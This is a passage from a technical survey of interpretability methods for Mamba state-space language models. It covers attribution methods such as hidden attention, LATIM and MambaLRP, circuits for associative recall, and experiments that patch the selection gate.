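α_ij = (a_(j+1) ··· a_i) Δ_j (C_i · B_j)

The last factor is a dot product between a query and a key. The products of decays form a lower-triangular table that multiplies these dot products entry by entry. If every a_t were 1, this table would be the causal mask that transformers use to hide later tokens, and the head would compute linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Mamba-2 is linear attention with a mask whose entries shrink with distance, at a rate that depends on the text. Dao and Gu's title, *Transformers are SSMs*, refers to this correspondence.

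Mamba-2 has one matrix per head, so a researcher can look at all of them. It also can't use the two-slot trick described above. If all three tokens have the same B, a C of (1, −1) has a dot product of zero with each of them and the head reads nothing. A Mamba-2 head can favour an older token over a newer one only if the older token was written to the state more strongly or its B vector matches C better.

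### Steps outside the matrix

Each input x_j has already passed through the short convolution and a SiLU, so it mixes token j with the three tokens before it rather than representing token j alone. In the three-token example, token 1 can be part of all three inputs and reach output 3 with the weights 0.333, 0.037 and 1. A plot that shows 0.333 for token 1 may understate that token's influence and attribute the rest to tokens 2 and 3. After the recurrence, the output gate rescales every channel, W_o mixes the channels, and later blocks process the result.

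Ali and colleagues adapt two transformer methods to account for the later steps. Attention rollout averages each block's matrices over all channels, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results across blocks. Its output is the same whichever prediction one wants to explain. Mamba-Attribution is specific to a prediction because it multiplies the averaged matrix by gradients at the block's output, after the output gate. It then sets negative products to zero. Neither method separates the tokens that the short convolution has mixed.

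Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, follow each token through the whole block instead. Let u_(m←j) be the part of the convolution's result at position m that comes from token j. With the usual filter length, this part exists only at positions j to j+3. Token j's share of the recurrence's output at position i, and then of the block's update to the residual stream, is

v_(i←j) = Σ_m α_im SiLU(u_(m←j))

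T_i(j) = W_o [SiLU(W_g r_i) ⊙ v_(i←j)]

The first line sums over all the routes from token j through the convolution. The second applies the output gate and the output projection. For Mamba-2, Pitorro and Treviso also apply the block's normalisation, with its scaling fixed at its value from the actual run. The diagonal of α here includes a learned multiple of the current input that Mamba's code adds to the output.

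The SiLU makes this decomposition approximate. If one token contributes 3 to the convolution's result and its neighbour contributes −2, the block computes SiLU(1) = 0.73, but applying the SiLU to each part separately gives 2.86 and −0.24, which add up to 2.62. Pitorro and Treviso also tried linear and quadratic approximations of the SiLU, but applying it to each part gave the smallest error in every layer. That error grows with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 to 0.57 in the last third. When they continued training this model without the SiLU, the decomposition became exact. Translation quality (83.3 on COMET, against 83.4) and the agreement between LATIM's scores and word alignments hardly changed.

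T_i(j) is a vector, so it must be reduced to a single score. The simplest score is its length. ALTI instead measures how much subtracting T_i(j) shrinks the output. A third option, ALTI-Logit, measures how far T_i(j) pushes the model towards a particular next token and combines the results across layers.

### Tracing a prediction backwards

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces a prediction back to the input using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the model's score for an answer and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The central requirement, called conservation, is that the shares add up to the same total before and after every layer. In the simplest version, an input's share is its value times its gradient. This conserves the total in a linear layer but not in three parts of a Mamba block.

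The SiLU computes xσ(x), where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2 its output is 1.76, but input times gradient gives a relevance of 2.18, which is 0.42 too high. At x = −2 the output is −0.24 and the product is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat σ(x) as a constant when they compute the gradient, which makes the product equal the output.

In the recurrence, an input contributes through its own write and also helps to set Δ, B and C. The gradient includes both effects, and the second breaks conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore treat the decays, the write factors and C as constants. This leaves the weighted sum from the start of this section. In the three-token example, the output of 1.703 divides into 0.666, 0.037 and 1. MambaLRP thus uses the hidden attention weights, multiplied by the inputs, without computing the matrix. It needs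 only one forward and one backward pass, whereas the full matrices grow with the square of the text's length.

The block multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate, and both depend on the input. If the recurrence gives 3 and the gate is 0.5, the product is 1.5, but input times gradient assigns 1.5 to each factor, counting the result twice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold half of the product constant, which leaves 0.75 for each factor. Pitorro and Treviso assign all 1.5 to the recurrence. Both methods preserve the total, so conservation is no reason to prefer either, but in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiments the even split gave more accurate explanations than assigning everything to one factor.

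With these rules, the relevance scores of all input tokens add up to almost the model's output score, and the difference comes from bias terms, which don't belong to any token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the method to Mamba-130M on 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The tokens most relevant to the next word were usually among the last few, but some were spread throughout the text.

### Tests of faithfulness

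An explanation is faithful if it identifies the inputs that the model used. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens or image patches in order of relevance. If the explanation ranks them correctly, replacing the most relevant first should quickly lower the model's score, while replacing the least relevant first should have little effect. They measured the area between the two score curves, so higher is better. The text columns below are for Mamba-2.8B and the image column is for a small vision Mamba.

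| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | Medical BIOS (occupations) | SNLI (inference) | ImageNet (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Input times gradient | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients (averaged along a path from a blank input) | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 1.217 |
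| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the three rules | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 4.715 |

The recurrence rule matters most of the three. On SST-2 with Mamba-130M, the full method scored 1.978. The score fell to 1.943 without the SiLU rule, 1.721 without the gate rule, and 0.577 without the recurrence rule. This is good evidence for the hidden attention weights, because the recurrence rule is the step that holds them constant.

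Ali and colleagues ran their own deletion tests. When they removed the most relevant patches first from a vision Mamba's input, the area under the accuracy curve was 16.6 with Mamba-Attribution, 17.3 with the raw matrices and 18.8 with rollout, where lower is better. When they removed the least relevant patches first, rollout preserved accuracy best. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba-Attribution scored 0.915 on a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba, while an established transformer method scored 0.909 on a similar Pythia model. They include the Pythia figure only for context, since scores from different models are weak evidence for comparing methods. They did not test a rival method on the same Mamba.

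They do compare Mamba-Attribution with MambaLRP, the LRP method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, on segmentation, which measures how well a heatmap covers the object in an image. Mamba-Attribution has the higher overlap, 54.2% against 50.0%, although MambaLRP was far ahead on ImageNet in the table above. The two tests measure different things. A model may recognise an elephant by its tusks, and a heatmap that marks only the tusks would be faithful but overlap poorly with the elephant's outline. In one image, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese that seems to have influenced the model, and a segmentation test would count that as an error. Deletion is the better test of faithfulness, but it is imperfect because a replacement token still passes through the recurrence, where it writes to the state and makes older content decay.

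Pitorro and Treviso instead chose tasks where they knew which tokens should interact. They trained Mamba models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each output should depend on the matching input or one of its neighbours. AUC measures how well a method ranks these expected links above all others, and 0.5 is chance. On Mamba-2, LATIM with vector lengths scored 0.98 and the hidden attention matrix scored 0.79. On Mamba-1 the gap was smaller, 0.88 against 0.84, and MambaLRP scored 0.40.

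Pitorro and Treviso also fine-tuned Mamba on translation and compared each method's scores with word alignments. For German to English with Mamba-130M and reference alignments, the error was 0.46 for LATIM, 0.50 for MambaLRP, 0.84 for the hidden attention matrix and 0.86 for Mamba-Attribution. On a second German–English set, with reference alignments from an automatic aligner, the error was 0.47 for LATIM and 0.65 for MambaLRP. The comparison favours LATIM somewhat, because they report its best single layer, while MambaLRP combines all layers. MambaLRP beat ALTI-Logit, the version of LATIM that combines layers, on every translation set they tried. Agreement with an alignment is also indirect evidence, since a model may choose a word for reasons other than the source word it translates.

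The large gap between LATIM (0.46) and the bare matrix (0.84) suggests that the steps around the recurrence matter a great deal. It doesn't show which step matters most, because LATIM adds the convolution, the actual size of the inputs, the output gate and the projection together.

### Influence on all later outputs

In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) measure how strongly a token affects everything that follows. They borrow two ideas from control theory: controllability, the degree to which inputs can steer a system's state, and observability, the degree to which the state shows in the outputs. Their Influence Score for a token adds up the sizes of its effects on a layer's outputs, from its own position to the end of the text. This is the sum of the absolute values in the token's column of the hidden attention matrix. The three columns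 in the example sum to 2.24, 0.14 and 1.

The Influence Score sums a column of the matrix, so it adds up one token's effects on the outputs at all positions, whereas a row shows how much each token affects a single output. The score comes from the same authors' work on vision models, where summing over positions makes sense because those models average the outputs at all positions before classifying an image. A language model predicts the next token from the last position alone. An early token can therefore have a high Influence Score because it affected many intermediate outputs, even if little of it remains at the end.

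The algorithm in Mabrok and Zafari's paper also differs from the recurrence. It uses B without Δ, so it omits how strongly the selection gate writes a token, and it applies each decay one step late. It scores the three tokens 2.90, 2 and 1, so token 2, which the gate almost skips, gets twice the score of token 3. Because it takes the absolute value in each slot separately, it also counts contributions that would cancel when the model reads the state.

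Mabrok and Zafari ran six experiments on Mamba-130M and two versions of Mamba-2.8B. On reasoning prompts, the mean score was 127 in the small model and 214 and 292 in the larger ones. In all three models, it was 6 to 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. They interpret higher scores as greater capacity, but the score has no fixed scale, so a model whose B and C contain larger numbers would also score higher.

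Prompts with the critical information at the end had higher average scores than prompts with it at the start (282 against 254 in one of the larger models), which Mabrok and Zafari interpret as a bias towards recent tokens. However, the prompts differ in wording, and an average over all tokens does not isolate the effect of the critical ones. According to the paper's abstract, only one model ranks content words above function words, but according to its results section, all three do. Mabrok and Zafari did not test whether deleting high-scoring tokens changed predictions, and they did not compare the score with other methods.

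### Whether a weight explains a prediction

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues doubt that attention-based explanations are reliable, citing earlier work in which attention weights did not always match the inputs that mattered. The same objection applies to Mamba's weights. In the example, the weight 0.333 becomes a contribution of 0.666 because the input is 2, but it would contribute nothing if the input were zero. Averaging over channels makes this worse, since a token can have a large weight in channels where its input is small. Ali and colleagues also obtained better heatmaps by discarding negative values, even though this moves the map further from the exact sum. Keeping the negative values lowered the segmentation overlap from 54.2% to 48.7%.

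However, the weights are part of the model's arithmetic, and the deletion tests show that they carry useful information. Mamba-Attribution beat every purely gradient-based method in all four columns of the table above, and MambaLRP lost most of its accuracy when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues stopped holding the weights constant. The evidence supports using the weights as one factor in a contribution, together with the input's value and the rest of the block, but not as an explanation on their own.

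Even a complete list of such contributions omits a token's influence through the selection gates. Hidden attention, LATIM and MambaLRP all treat these gates as fixed, although they depend on the text. In the three-token example, token 2 contributes 0.037 to the final output. But a gate of 1 at that position, as in the first section's variant of the example, would cut token 1's contribution from 0.666 to 0.271. Token 2 mainly affects the output by leaving the memory of token 1 almost intact, and none of these methods would attribute that effect to token 2.

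## The short convolution and recall of pairs from the context

The short convolution usually covers just four tokens, and the hidden attention matrix leaves it out. Most researchers who trained small Mamba models to look up pairs in a text found that the models relied on the convolution.

The task is associative recall. A model reads a list of keys and values, followed by one of the keys, and must output the matching value. After the sequence

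A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the answer is 3. The letters are ordinary tokens, unrelated to the matrices A and C of the recurrence, and "key" and "value" here mean the two halves of a pair, not attention's vectors. The pairs change from text to text, so the model can't store them in its weights. It has to link 3 to C while reading and use that link when C returns. In a harder version, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), the model must answer for several keys in the same text.

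### Induction in a transformer

Transformers solve this task by induction, a circuit that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It has two steps, in two different attention layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity. The residual vector at 3 now shows that the current token is 3 and that the previous one was C.
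2. In the later layer, a head at the final C looks for a position whose previous token was C. It finds the position of 3 and copies 3 into the residual vector at the final C, where the model makes its prediction.

The second head can find the token that came after C only if an earlier layer has already stored "previous token was C" at that token's position, so one layer of standard attention isn't enough to recall the pair.

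### Corrupting and restoring a key

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several architectures from scratch on this task and used activation patching to compare how they solve it. Each text had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, with a divider before the query. The models had two layers, numbered 0 and 1, and widths from 16 to 256. At width 256, the likelihood of the right answer was 100% for attention and 90.3% for Mamba. Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention, nearly matched attention, while two older state-space designs, H3 and Hyena, did much worse.

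For the patching test, Arora and colleagues corrupted the key in the list. In the example, replacing the first C with H gives A 2 H 3 F 9 D 1 C, so nothing in the text links C to 3. They then restored the residual vector at one position, just before layer 1, to its value from the original run. The share of the lost likelihood that this recovered shows where the information about the key was at that point in the network.

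| Position restored before layer 1 | What a recovered answer implies |
|---|---|
| The value, 3 | Layer 0 has copied the key to the value's position, and layer 1 does the lookup |
| The query, the final C | Layer 0 has already brought the answer to the query |
| The key, the first C | Layer 0 has not yet moved the key's information, and layer 1 does the whole task |

In nearly all attention models, restoring the value's position recovered the answer completely, as expected if they use induction. In most Mamba models, including the best ones, only restoring the query's position recovered the answer, so layer 0 had done the whole task.

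Experiments with one-layer models agree with this. One-layer attention failed, while one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy at width 256, higher than the 91.25% of two-layer Mamba. A two-layer model could in principle leave its second layer unused, so its lower score probably reflects difficulty in training. Three-layer Mamba usually still used its first layer.

A Mamba block moves information between positions twice, first in the convolution and then in the recurrence, so a single block could perform both steps of induction. Patching between layers cannot show what happens inside a layer, so it does not establish the conclusion in the paper's first version, from May 2025, that Mamba retrieves the value directly without first linking it to the key.

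### The convolution links, the recurrence retrieves

Arora and colleagues then trained Mamba models with convolutions of different lengths. A convolution of length one only rescales each channel, and models with this length failed at recall. Performance jumped at length two, the shortest length at which the convolution carries information from the previous position. They trained each model with its own convolution rather than removing it after training, so unfamiliar activations can't explain the failure at length one.

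They also traced the key's information inside layer 0. The convolution brings the key and the value together at one position, and the recurrence retrieves the value when the key appears again. A revised version of the paper therefore counts Mamba's solution as induction too, with both steps in one block.

In nine of the trained models, the key's information moved to the position of the next key. In only one did it move to the position of the value, where transformers combine the pair. In the example, the nine models therefore combine C and 3 at F. A convolution of length four covers 2, C, 3 and F at that position, so it has access to both the key and the value. A convolution of length two covers only 3 and F there, so a model with this length must combine the pair at 3 instead. Both lengths support recall, which suggests that the exact position matters little.

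This also helps to explain why Based seemed to work differently from Mamba in the first test. Based's first layer is a short convolution and its second is linear attention, so patching between the layers falls between the linking and retrieval steps. Mamba has completed both steps by that point. Part of the contrast between the two models may therefore come from how their designers divided them into layers rather than from a different algorithm.

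### Circuits built by hand

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, wrote down a complete set of weights with which one simplified Mamba layer solves the task. Their layer is linear, with no output gate and no decay. The input projection makes two copies of each token's vector x_t. A convolution of length two leaves one copy in place and moves the other one position later, so each position holds both the current token and the previous one. The layer computes B_t from the previous token and C_t from the current one. The part of the state that matters for the answer is then

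h_t = h_(t−1) + x_t x_(t−1)ᵀ

y_t = h_t x_t = Σ_(τ≤t) x_τ (x_(τ−1) · x_t)

Each token goes into the state under the token before it. If every token has its own coordinate, the dot product is 1 when two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. For the final C, the sum has these terms:

| Token written | Stored under | Match with the query C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 1 |
| F | 3 | 0 |
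| 9 | F | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | D | 0 |
| C (the query) | 1 | 0 |

Only 3 remains. Entries such as C stored under 2 are useless but harmless, because no query is a digit. Giving each token its own coordinate would require vectors at least as long as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so a practical model uses shorter vectors that are only nearly orthogonal. The lookup then returns the right value plus some noise from the other pairs, which limits how many pairs a state can hold. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a data structure that stores entries under compressed versions of their keys.

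Koren and colleagues also checked whether training produces this circuit. Different weights can perform the same computation, because a rotation in one matrix can be reversed in the next. They therefore multiplied the matrices together into two products that such rotations don't affect. One shows which tokens the layer compares, and the other shows which tokens it outputs. In trained linear models, the layer compared the current token almost only with the token before each stored one, and it output the stored token. They could also project the recurrent state back onto the vocabulary and approximately recover the list of pairs.

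Removing the convolution from a simplified block made recall fail completely. This is unavoidable in the linear layer because, without decay, the state is a sum of writes that each depend on one token, so A 2 C 3 and A 3 C 2 leave the same state. The decay in a full Mamba makes the state depend on order, so this ablation is weak evidence about the full model. Arora and colleagues' experiment with different lengths is better evidence.

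Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, built circuits for MQAR that keep more of the real architecture. Mamba-2 has separate convolution filters for x, B and C, so it can shift only B by one position, which produces the same scheme as in the table above.

Mamba-1 computes B and C from the same convolved vector that it writes to the state. Huang and colleagues handle this by giving keys a coordinate of size 2 and values a coordinate of size 1, and by setting the convolution and its nonlinearity to

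x̂_t = ReLU(x_(t−1) + 2x_t − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. At the position of 3, the entry for C is 2 − 1 = 1 and the entry for 3 is 2 − 1 = 1, so the pair survives. At the position of F, the entry for F is 4 − 1 = 3, but the entry for 3 is 1 − 1 = 0. This removes the false pair of 3 and F. Without this filter, the layer would also store 3 under F, and a later query for F would return both 3 and 9.

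The circuits need the following sizes, up to constant factors, for κ keys and a vocabulary of |V| tokens. S4D, which Huang and colleagues placed inside a Mamba block, is an older recurrence with fixed Δ, B and C.

| Recurrence | Width | Slots per channel | Selects the value with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | κ + log \|V\| | κ | C |
| Mamba-2 | log κ + log \|V\| | log κ | C |
| S4D | κ log \|V\| | 1 | The output gate |

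In texts of 100 tokens with 4 to 32 keys, these sizes separated the trained models that reached perfect accuracy from the others reasonably well. Agreement in size doesn't show that the trained models use the same circuits, and Huang and colleagues say other solutions may exist.

### What input selectivity adds

The S4D circuit shows that Mamba can solve MQAR without any input dependence in its recurrence. The convolution detects each key–value pair, and the state stores the values in a separate group of channels for each key. When a query arrives, the output gate lets only that key's group through. A selective recurrence can solve the task with a much smaller model.

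In another of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a model must output the fifth token of a random sequence of 50. They removed the convolution and output gate from the models, which then had to rely on the recurrence. Mamba reached an accuracy of 1.00 when its input included each token's position, but only 0.08 when it didn't. S4D stayed below 0.1 in both cases. A trained Mamba erased its state at most steps before the target token and preserved it from then on. Mamba needs the positions because its selection gate, Δ, depends only on the current input, and a random token contains no information about its position.

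Huang and colleagues explain this advantage more generally. A slot whose gate can switch between almost zero and a very large value can add up the inputs from a chosen point onwards. Subtracting one such slot from another isolates a single stretch of the text. A slot with a fixed gate can only weight the past by a smooth exponential curve. For functions with a fixed number of sudden jumps, they prove that Mamba can achieve an approximation error that shrinks exponentially as the number of slots N grows, while their bound for S4D shrinks only like 1/N.

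Mamba's gates can be too coarse for some kinds of recall. Suppose a text contains C 3 and later C 7, and the model must return the most recent value for C. It should erase 3 without losing the value it stored for another key, F. In the circuit for Mamba-1, each key has its own slot in every channel, but one Δ controls all the slots of a channel, so clearing the entry for C also weakens the entry for F. Huang and colleagues propose a variant, Mamba-Δ⊤, that has a separate gate for each slot and shares these gates across all channels. They construct an exact one-layer solution for it. In their experiments, the variant matched or outperformed ordinary Mamba at every size.

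### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a fixed shift is enough to link them. In ordinary language, the distance between related words usually varies. For example, a model should complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" with "John", but the distance between "John" and "chicken" would change if the text began "John had some chicken".

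Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to include this variation. A random grammar generates nested sequences in which each group of symbols ends with a parent symbol. The model is then given one symbol and must return its parent, which may be any number of positions away. In their main setting, with a vocabulary of 20 symbols, Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. The mechanisms were mostly the same as before. Attention and Based moved the key's information to the value's position before looking it up. In Mamba, restoring the activations at that position did not recover the answer.

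Mamba trained without a convolution gave a different result. It failed at ordinary recall but still learned Treecall, scoring 93.4% at width 256, somewhat less than with a convolution. This time, restoring the value's position recovered most of the performance. The recurrence in layer 0 had brought the key's information to the parent symbol, and layer 1 did the lookup. Mamba can therefore learn induction across two layers, as a transformer does, but with recurrences in place of attention heads.

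It is less clear why the same model fails on the simpler task. A recurrence can approximate a shift by one position. If all gates are 3 in the two-slot channel from the previous section that cancels the newest input, the previous token has about 19 times the weight of the token before it. A two-layer Mamba without a convolution could probably use this to link adjacent tokens, so its failure may reflect what training tends to produce rather than what the architecture can represent.

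High scores on Treecall also reflect some memorisation. The grammar makes some pairs more common than others, and models could often still guess the answer after Arora and colleagues corrupted the key. Even one-layer attention, which failed at ordinary recall, scored 74.69%. Arora and colleagues also withheld a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs from training. Attention at width 256 scored 95.62% on familiar pairs and 68.12% on new ones. Mamba also generalised to new pairs, but it seemed to memorise more than the other architectures. The patching results were largely the same for familiar and new pairs, so they probably reflect a real retrieval mechanism as well as guessing.

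### Learning rates and a conflicting ablation

A model can fail at recall because it cannot represent a solution or because training did not find one. To separate these explanations, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained more than 3,000 models on MQAR and a copying task. Attention learned MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most rates and near perfect within a narrow window that the settings in an earlier benchmark could miss. With finer tuning, Mamba solved tasks with sequences much longer than the model's width, contrary to earlier reports.

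*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* supports the same explanation by showing that copying and recall become substantially easier to learn when Mamba's training starts from weights that make its layers behave more like attention. A fixed-size state still limits memory, but both results make a failed training run weak evidence about what Mamba can do. Arora and colleagues tried learning rates across three orders of magnitude, which reduces this problem in their comparisons but doesn't eliminate it.

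Okpekpe and Orvieto's results on one-layer models agree with those of Arora and colleagues. A well-tuned Mamba solves MQAR with one layer, while one layer of attention does no better than guessing. Adding a simple convolution lets the one-layer transformer solve MQAR too. This fits the two-step account well, because the convolution makes the link that would otherwise require an earlier attention layer.

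But Okpekpe and Orvieto also report that Mamba's token mixer still works on MQAR without its convolution, which conflicts with Arora and colleagues' finding that it fails. The two tasks differ in ways that could matter. Arora and colleagues asked one question per text and used separate sets of tokens for keys and values. Okpekpe and Orvieto asked several questions per text, which gives a model more feedback during training, and let any token be a key or a value. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Mamba tends to use its convolution to link pairs when it has one, but not that every Mamba needs it.

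Okpekpe and Orvieto also looked for signs of induction in the training curves. In two-layer transformers, the loss drops suddenly when induction heads form. Mamba's loss mostly fell more smoothly, and they saw no clear evidence of induction heads forming. However, their one-layer transformer showed a similar drop and still failed at the task, so the shape of the curve is not a reliable sign of the mechanism. Arora and colleagues' patching experiments test the mechanism more directly.

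### From small models to pretrained ones

The small models in these studies mostly had one to three layers and were trained only on the task. A pretrained language model has many more layers and learns from ordinary text, where keys and values can be several tokens long and far apart. Even among the small models, changing the task or removing one component was enough to change the mechanism, so a pretrained Mamba may not solve recall with the circuit in the table above. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only synthetic tasks, and Koren and colleagues leave open whether their results transfer to language modelling.

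Koren and colleagues tested recall in pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their prompts listed random pairs such as "bxwgemhg=64304" and ended with one of the keys. Every model became less accurate as the number of pairs grew, and the largest model did best. One would expect this from a memory of limited size, but it doesn't show how the models recall the pairs. A random eight-letter key normally takes up several tokens, so shifting a single token by one position would not be enough to link the key to its value. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) also argues that Mamba can rely on local patterns in MQAR, which would let it score well without a general ability to recall.

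The small models suggest a mechanism to look for in pretrained models, in which a convolution moves information about one token to a later position, where the recurrence can store it together with something else. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* reports evidence that the convolutions of layer 39 in a pretrained model shift names one position forward. This supports the idea that pretrained models also use the convolution to move information, but it isn't evidence that they complete the lookup in the same block. Hybrid models need separate tests because they can use attention heads for retrieval instead.

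## The selection gate

The short convolution can bring a key and its value together, but the model can use the pair later only if it stays in the recurrent state. Whether it stays depends largely on the selection gate, Δ. Every token has a Δ in every channel or head, so a plot of these values resembles a map of token importance. Some methods interpret Δ this way. For example, DeciMamba, which Yarden and colleagues cite, uses Δ to score each token's importance when shortening long texts.

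Two papers from 2026 tested what the gates do by changing them, and their results seem to conflict. Yarden and colleagues could make retrieval succeed or fail by changing the gates at ten tokens. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang changed the gates of about 250 heads and saw almost no effect.

### What a gate value measures

A linear projection turns the current token's vector into one number per channel or head, s_t, which includes a learned bias. The softplus function then makes it positive:

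Δ_t = softplus(s_t) = ln(1 + e^(s_t))

Gu and Dao chose this function to match the gates of older recurrent networks. With A = −1, the fraction of the old state that survives is exp(−Δ_t) = 1/(1 + e^(s_t)). Values of −2, 0 and 2 for s_t give gates of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13, which keep 88%, 50% and 12% of the old state. They expected trained models to use low gates to skip fillers such as "um", and high gates to clear the state between unrelated documents.

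An attention score depends on a pair of positions, while Mamba sets Δ for each token individually. Suppose a text lists door codes for Ann and Bob and then asks for one of them. An attention head at the end of the text can give a high weight to the code of whichever person the question names. Mamba sets its gates at both codes before it reaches the question, so they are the same in either case. Only the read-out vector C, which comes from the later token, can still differ.

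If the question comes first, earlier layers can carry information about it into the residual vectors at the codes, and Δ can then favour the right code. The first layer of a Mamba-2 model can't do this because the residual vector there is just the token's embedding, so a 7 gets the same gates in every phone number.

A token with a low Δ can still have influence. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) studied a small vision Mamba that rates lung nodules in CT scans. Parveen and Zia added a gate that can set an image patch's Δ to exactly zero, and listed five routes by which a patch can still affect a block's output: the convolution's input, Δ, a direct connection around the recurrence, the output gate and the residual stream. A patch with a Δ of zero writes nothing at its own position, but it can still reach the state through the convolution, as tokens did when Sen Sharma and colleagues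 tried to cut a single link.

Parveen and Zia completely removed a patch's influence by blocking it at the convolution's input and leaving its position out of the final average, whether or not they also set Δ to zero. In 15 trained models, changing the contents of patches blocked this way had no effect on the outputs. When they did not take both steps, the largest change was between 4.1 and 6.7 logits. The gate they added ranked patches by importance less accurately than MambaLRP and hidden attention did. This result may not apply to Mamba's own Δ, because they trained the added gate partly on outlines of the nodules. The routes they identified for a patch's influence do apply to ordinary Mamba blocks, which have the same ones.

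Differences in Δ can also be too small to support an analyst's interpretation of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) tested whether a six-layer Mamba uses finer time steps during a market crisis. The mean Δ stayed between about 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and type of market, and the values for rising and falling markets differed by about 1%. With A = −1, even a change across the full range would only reduce the fraction of the previous state kept from 48.8% to 48.1%.

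### Retrieval with the question first

Researchers usually attribute Mamba's retrieval failures to the limited capacity of its recurrent state. Yarden and colleagues designed a task in which capacity should not be the limit. The prompt tells the model whose phone number to remember, lists names with random ten-digit numbers, and then asks for that person's number. A model that recognises the right entry has to keep only ten digits, or about 33 bits. One layer's recurrent state in the models they tested contains 1,048,576 values.

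Yarden and colleagues tested two Mamba-2 models, each with 128 heads per layer. Nvidia's model has 8 billion parameters and 56 layers and was trained on general text. Mistral's Codestral Mamba has 7.3 billion parameters and 64 layers and specialises in code. They gave Nvidia's model phonebooks of up to 200 entries and Codestral phonebooks of up to 500. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew.

A second version of the task put the word "target" in front of the correct entry. This more than doubled the accuracy of Nvidia's model on long phonebooks, although accuracy still fell as the phonebooks got longer.

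Yarden and colleagues then examined how the word changed the models internally. In a version of the task with professions instead of phone numbers, marking the entry let their state probes read the right answer more accurately and from earlier layers. They concluded that the model fails on the unmarked prompt mainly because it doesn't store the answer properly, rather than because it can't read out a stored answer. The gates were also higher, on average, at the target's digits than at other digits, and the mark made this difference larger and moved it to earlier layers.

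To test whether the gates cause the difference in accuracy, they ran both versions of each prompt and copied Δ at the target's ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompts. Copying the gates in the opposite direction lowered the accuracy of the marked prompts to the unmarked level. The copying covers every head in every layer, so in Nvidia's model it replaces 10 × 128 × 56 = 71,680 gate values.

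Yarden and colleagues also multiplied the gates at the ten digits in the unmarked prompt by a constant. Large factors brought accuracy close to 100%, while factors below 1 could bring it close to zero. This tests the mechanism but is not a practical remedy, because it requires knowing in advance which entry is correct.

It is not obvious that scaling should work, because a higher gate also erases more of the old state. The first digit has to survive the gates of the other nine. In a head with A = −1 and the same gate at all ten digits, its weight in the state after the tenth digit is

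Δ exp(−9Δ)

This equals 0.009 for a gate of 0.01 and 0.032 for a gate of 0.05, peaks at 0.041 when the gate Δ is 1/9, and falls to 0.006 at a gate of 0.5. Multiplying the gates by five therefore raises the value for a head that starts at 0.01 but lowers it for one that starts at 0.1. Since scaling improved accuracy so much, many of the heads that matter probably have low gates at these digits or decay slowly.

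### Relevance reaches the gates late

Yarden and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish the target entry from the others, using the residual vector at each number's last digit. The probes succeeded after one or two layers with the mark, but their performance levelled off only after nearly ten without it. A second set of probes used the layer's 128 gate values instead. The target became distinguishable from the gates gradually, over about ten layers, starting near the layer where it first became distinguishable in the residual vector, so this also happened later in the unmarked prompt.

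Some of this lag is unavoidable. Before the softplus, a Mamba-2 layer's gates are a linear projection of the normalised residual vector, so a linear probe can't find anything in them that isn't already in that vector. The gate probe also reads only 128 numbers, while the residual probe reads 4,096. The lag matters only if it affects the layers that retrieval depends on.

To find these layers, Yarden and colleagues patched the gates in the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a stretch of early and middle layers. At the start of this stretch, the residual vector already identified the target, but the gates did not yet reflect it well. Patching the residual vector at the ten digits, which also changes B, C and the input to the state, produced a similar curve. Yarden and colleagues conclude that poorly set gates are the main problem in these layers.

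Patching the early layers first limits what the experiment can show about deeper layers. Once the early layers have the right gates, the later layers receive better inputs, so patching the later layers may add little even if they matter in an ordinary run.

### Failure without a full state

The model often fails the task even though it needs to keep only one number. Raising the gates at that number's digits almost eliminates the failures, although the model still reads the rest of the phonebook afterwards. The state can therefore hold the number until the end, so its limited size alone does not explain the failures.

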